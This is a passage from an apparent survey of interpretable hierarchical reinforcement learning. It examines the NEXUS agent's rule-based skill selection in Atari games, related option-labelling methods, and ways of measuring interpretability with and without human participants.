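The agent receives a list of objects instead of the screen. In Seaquest, the list includes the positions of the submarine, enemies and divers, along with the oxygen level. At every step, a meta-policy (the policy over options) picks a skill, and that skill's neural network picks an action. A skill lasts as long as the meta-policy keeps picking it, so the skills need no termination functions.

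The Seaquest agent has three skills. "Rescue divers" earns reward when the number of divers aboard goes up, and "surface" earns 0.1 when the oxygen refills. "Fight enemies" earns 1 when the game score rises and loses 1 when the submarine loses a life. The name "fight enemies" is narrower than its reward, which would also fit "score points without dying".

Every skill learns from every step, whichever one was active. At step t, skill n's network moves its value estimate for the chosen action towards

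R_{n,t} = r_{n,t} + γ[λ · R_{n,t+1} + (1 − λ) · max_a Q_n(s_{t+1}, a)]

where r_{n,t} is that skill's own reward and Q_n is its own value estimate. The setting λ determines how far the target relies on the rewards that followed and how far on the network's current estimates. Suppose the submarine picks up a diver by accident while fighting. The rescue skill's reward is 1 for that step. If its target for the next step is 0.4, its best estimate there is 0.6, γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.65, the new target is 1 + 0.99 × (0.26 + 0.21), or about 1.47. The surfacing skill learns from the same step with a reward of 0. As in HO2, a skill can therefore improve even if the meta-policy rarely picks it.

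### Choosing a skill in Seaquest

NEXUS comes in three versions. In the neural version, a network learns which skill leads to the highest game score. An observer can see which skill is active but not why the network chose it. The symbolic version replaces this network with fixed rules:

1. If oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard, surface.
2. Otherwise, if an enemy is close, fight.
3. Otherwise, if a diver is available, rescue.
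4. Otherwise, fight.

Oxygen counts as low below 10, and an enemy counts as close within 40 pixels.

Suppose the oxygen level is 35, three divers are aboard, a shark is 30 pixels away and another diver is in view. The first rule doesn't apply, but the second does, so the agent fights the shark. Once the shark is gone, the third rule applies and the agent goes to pick up the diver. If the oxygen drops to 9 on the way, the agent surfaces, even if it has almost reached the diver or another shark has appeared. Anyone who can read the rules can predict these choices, but not the submarine's route.

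In the neuro-symbolic version, the rules only determine which skills are allowed. They always allow fighting, allow rescuing when a diver is available, and allow surfacing when oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard. A network then picks the allowed skill with the highest estimated game score. In the same situation, a reader would know that the agent won't surface but not whether it will fight or rescue.

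The network makes most of the choices. In Seaquest, this version spent about 20 per cent of its steps rescuing divers, which was 30 per cent of the steps where rescuing was allowed. It spent 7 per cent of its steps surfacing, which was 70 per cent of the steps where surfacing was allowed. Rescuing must therefore have been allowed in about two thirds of all steps, so the rules alone could have settled the choice in at most about a third. Low oxygen doesn't guarantee surfacing, because the agent did something else in 30 per cent of the steps where surfacing was allowed.

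A person can't read how the network chooses among the allowed skills, but the agent's performance depends on those choices. When Emunds and colleagues replaced the network with random choices among the allowed skills, each held for at least 20 steps, both the score and progress towards the game's goals fell, especially in Seaquest.

### Skills, scores and the goals in the manual

Emunds and colleagues tested NEXUS in Seaquest, in Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs platforms to reach her baby, and in Crafter, an open-ended game of survival and tool-making. They compared it with methods including PQN, the non-hierarchical method that NEXUS extends, and HPQN, a hierarchical version of PQN without separate rewards for the skills. In the Atari games, they also compared it with PPO. They trained each method six times.

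Emunds and colleagues scored every agent on the skill rewards to measure whether it had learned the skills. The comparison agents mostly did well on one skill, which was shooting enemies in Seaquest and handling threats in Kangaroo. NEXUS acquired the skills more evenly, and in Crafter it learned all five, while PQN focused on some of them. Because the other agents never received these rewards, the comparison tests whether training worked. It doesn't establish that each network can do its job alone, since the paper reports no experiment in which one skill was removed or run by itself.

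A further experiment helps explain the benefit. It gave PQN the same skill rewards and used the symbolic rules to decide which reward applied at each step. This agent had the same information as symbolic NEXUS but only one network, and it did much worse. Two fixed mixtures of the rewards also fell short. Written rewards were therefore not enough without a separate network for each one.

The next table gives average results in the standard games, followed by results for the same agents in simplified versions with no enemies or other threats. NUDGE is an earlier method whose rules choose individual actions, and BlendRL combines such rules with a neural policy. HPQN is missing because the published table omits it.

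| Method | Seaquest score | Divers collected | Kangaroo score | Level completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 915 → 0 | 6.7 → 4.7 | 550 → 150 | 33% → 33% |
| PQN | 1,361 → 0 | 4.8 → 4.0 | 950 → 339 | 47% → 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 → 0 | 9.2 → 6.7 | 1,889 → 551 | 71% → 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 → 9,417 | 12.4 → 41.0 | 1,030 → 449 | 84% → 52% |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2,186 → 2,483 | 10.8 → 15.3 | 909 → 675 | 86% → 72% |
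| NUDGE | 47 → 113 | 4.1 → 7.3 | 1,522 → 1,967 | 110% → 102% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 → 24,756 | 15.8 → 55.6 | 1,956 → 1,944 | 102% → 118% |

In the standard games, NEXUS made more progress than PPO and PQN on the goals described in the manuals, rescuing divers and climbing to the baby. Emunds and colleagues interpret this as less reward hacking, meaning the agent relies less on shortcuts that raise the score without playing the game as intended. Some of this progress is built in, because NEXUS has skills that earn reward for pursuing these goals. More interestingly, pursuing the extra goals reduced the score little, if at all. In Seaquest, all three versions of NEXUS scored well above PPO and PQN.

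Removing the enemies from Seaquest makes the game easier for a person, but PPO, PQN and neural NEXUS all scored 0 without them. Symbolic NEXUS collected more than three times as many divers as it did with enemies present. This is because its second rule never applies when no enemy is nearby, so the agent goes straight for any available diver. The learned meta-policy doesn't guarantee this behavior. These results are good evidence that readable rules can help an agent when its environment changes.

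The Kangaroo results are less favourable. Emunds and colleagues describe the drops there as small, but the symbolic agent's average level completion fell from 84 to 52 per cent. NUDGE and BlendRL also got further than NEXUS in both versions of the game, and BlendRL collected more divers in Seaquest, although its results varied enormously between runs. Emunds and colleagues attribute these methods' strength in the simplified games to extensive hand-written logic. They may be right, but writing rules for choosing skills still saved work and shortened the rules without giving the best performance.

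NEXUS performed about as well as the other methods in Pong, Breakout and Freeway, but the paper notes that the learned skills aren't strictly necessary in these games. In Freeway, "move up" and "avoid crash" largely correspond to pressing forward and doing nothing, so a skill with a clear name can still be little more than a primitive action.

### Counting rules

Emunds and colleagues counted the rules, their conditions and the average number of conditions to check per decision, to measure readability without recruiting people.

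| Policy for Seaquest | Rules | Conditions | Checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| NEXUS, neuro-symbolic | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |

One NUDGE rule makes the submarine fire right if an enemy is visible at the same depth, the submarine is facing right, and the enemy is on that side. If a reader works down the list until a rule applies, reaching the first rule takes one check and the last takes all 46. The average over the 16 rules is 377/16, or 23.56. The four outcomes of symbolic NEXUS take 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks, an average of 3.

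This exaggerates the gap. The calculation counts every condition in each failed NUDGE rule, although a rule fails as soon as one condition is false. For NEXUS, it stops counting as soon as the outcome is clear. If each failed NUDGE rule took only one check, the average would be about 10.4, still more than three times the figure for NEXUS. Both averages give every outcome equal weight, however often it occurs in play.

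A bigger problem is that the two sets of rules choose different things. A reader who checks NUDGE's conditions knows whether the submarine will fire or which way it will move, but one who checks NEXUS's conditions knows only which neural network will decide. The neuro-symbolic version scores better than the symbolic one because the count ignores the network that makes the final choice. An agent that had collapsed to a single skill would need no checks, so it would score as perfectly interpretable.

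Emunds and colleagues claim that a person can see why a NEXUS agent selected a skill and what the skill's training rewarded, but they acknowledge that a person cannot see how the skill's network chooses actions. They did not test whether people understand NEXUS agents and left a user study to future work.

### What people had to supply

Skills in NEXUS have names and purposes from the start because it gives up unsupervised discovery, so a person doesn't have to watch videos and guess what each option does. Users can also easily change the agent's priorities by reordering the rules. However, NEXUS needs considerably more input than DUSDi, which needed the factors of the environment.

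First, the method needs object positions as input. In the main experiments, the agents received exact positions from the game, so they never had to detect objects on the screen. Emunds and colleagues also tested the agents with 10 per cent of detections missing and random errors of about three pixels. When these errors appeared only after training, every method performed much worse in Seaquest, though the two versions with rules still rescued a relatively high number of divers. NEXUS lost much less performance when the agents had also trained with the errors. In Kangaroo, errors introduced after training improved every method's performance, which makes the test hard to interpret.

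The method also needs a description of the task and someone to check the code. For the Atari games, Emunds and colleagues gave GPT-4o the manual and a list of the available variables. The model proposed skills and reward functions, then rules for choosing among the skills. The researchers kept most of the structure but changed every Atari reward function. They wrote the Crafter rewards by hand.

Some drafts contained serious mistakes, including two whose intended purpose was easy to read but whose code would have rewarded something else. The Seaquest draft calculated the number of divers aboard by subtracting the number of visible divers from six, so an empty sea would have counted as a full submarine. The Kangaroo draft gave the climbing skill 0.1 for each upward step and no penalty for going down, so the skill could have earned unlimited reward by going up and down the same ladder.

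The researchers also reordered GPT-4o's Seaquest rules so that surfacing came first instead of avoiding nearby threats. With a shark close by and an oxygen level of 5, an agent using GPT-4o's order would dodge, while one using the final order would surface. Both sets of rules are equally readable, which helps a person notice the difference but not judge which set is better.

Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues (2026) try to automate some of this checking in *SCALAR*. A language model proposes each skill with its preconditions, effects and reward code. Once the agent begins to succeed at the skill, the model corrects its original description by comparing it with successful attempts. For example, if a tool needs three pieces of iron but the description lists two, the skill may succeed only when the agent happens to find a third on the way. The record of that attempt shows that three are needed. In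 a simplified version of the crafting game Craftax, the agent collected a diamond in 88.2 per cent of attempts, 1.9 times the rate of the best alternative.

These corrections make the descriptions more accurate, but the skills are less independent than their separate descriptions suggest. Zabounidis and colleagues keep training earlier skills on the rewards that later ones earn, so the skill for collecting iron can learn not to leave the agent weak and next to an enemy. This makes the whole sequence more reliable, but a reader won't know about this behavior from the skill's written goal, which mentions only iron.

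A language model can also name options after the agent has found them. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Qin and colleagues (2026) create an option when the agent discovers a change in a short list of facts about the world. In an office grid, one option starts when the agent has coffee and ends when it has delivered the coffee, and the language model labels it "act(coffee, office)". When a later option gets the same label, the agent can reuse the stored policy instead of learning a new one. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game, the model gave the same label to moving between two ladders with and without a key, so one policy could be used in both cases.

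Here the label affects what the agent does, so a bad one could have consequences. But the method receives the facts in advance, and the office prompt lists the words the model may use as start and end points. The options it names already have readable boundaries, and the method would be much harder to apply to the unreadable options in Young and Sutton's controller room. Yao and colleagues also did not ask people whether the labels helped them predict the agent.

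### Predicting an agent from its capabilities

The Zelda study in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* offers some support for describing agents at the level of skills. It compared descriptions of an agent's capabilities with descriptions of its keystrokes. The study had 108 participants, but the results cover only 41 in the keystroke group and 43 in the capability group because the researchers discarded responses that failed quality checks.

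Each capability description listed conditions and effects. For example, if the monster was alive and next to the player, the player could reach a state in which the monster was defeated. Participants first chose a short label for each description, and the survey used their labels from then on. Between 84 and 100 per cent chose the correct label, depending on the capability. Everyone recognised "defeat Ganon" (Ganon is the monster), but 16 per cent mistook "pick key" for "break key".

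Participants then answered five questions about how to get from one game state to another. The capability group was significantly faster on all five. It was also more accurate, but the researchers report no significance test for that difference. Some of the advantage probably came from the length of the answers, since the keystroke group had to compare sequences of about a dozen keys in the published example.

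The result is only indirectly relevant to learned options. The researchers developed their method with agents that used hand-written policies or a standard search algorithm, in games with no randomness or hidden information. The capabilities described what an agent could achieve, not separate parts inside it. An agent with no options could have such capabilities, and a learned option might not match any of them. The questions were about how the player could reach a certain state, not about what an agent would do next.

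The study does suggest a useful check for NEXUS. The study's algorithm arrived at its descriptions of the agent's capabilities by asking the agent to get from one state to another and rejecting descriptions that conflicted with the result. In NEXUS, "surface" describes what the reward encourages, which the skill may not achieve. One could start the surfacing skill from many states, record how often it reaches the surface, and report that rate alongside the skill's name.

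### Measuring interpretability without users

In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) propose two substitutes for studies with people, which are expensive. They use the time a computer takes to calculate one action to represent the effort of following a single decision, and the policy's size in bytes to represent the effort of reading all of it.

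Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 policies by training simpler models, including decision trees, linear formulas and small networks, to imitate neural networks. They rewrote every policy as plain Python that performs one operation after another, because a neural network can look short if one line of code calls a large library, and it can run fast on special hardware. Without this step, small and large policies of the same type got almost the same scores.

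The two measures can disagree. Decision trees ran faster than neural networks because a tree follows only one branch for each decision, but a network could take up less space than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues say their results lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies, but they are referring to earlier published studies and recruited no participants of their own. The measures also don't capture whether a person understands the purpose of an action, so a short program full of unexplained numbers would score well.

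These measures would probably give the opposite result from counting rules if they were applied to a whole NEXUS agent. Each decision includes running a skill's neural network, which takes thousands of multiplications, so the agent would be about as slow to follow as one without options. It would also take longer to read, because it has several networks. Both results would be correct, because counting rules assesses only the choice of skill, while these measures would assess the choice of action.

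Kohler and colleagues suggest using their simpler policies as options in hierarchical agents, which would in principle make both levels readable. This could be difficult, since none of their simple policies reached the score they set for solving Seaquest. A single skill such as surfacing might be easier to express as a small program than the whole game, but they did not test this.

Other researchers have gone back to human participants. In the studies in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) and *ReShap* (2026), people see an Atari state and a readable policy and predict the agent's next action. They also report how much they trust the agent, which is a separate question. Language models could replace the participants, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cautions that they can bypass the explanation. A model might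 predict the right action from the game state alone.

People could do the same with NEXUS if the study focused on situations where the agent's choice is hard to guess without the rules. For example, with an oxygen level of 9 and a shark next to the submarine, the symbolic agent surfaces instead of fighting. If people who read the rules predicted this more often than people who saw only the game, the rules would have given them useful information about the agent. The study could also ask participants to predict the next button press, to measure how much a skill's name helps once its neural network controls the submarine.
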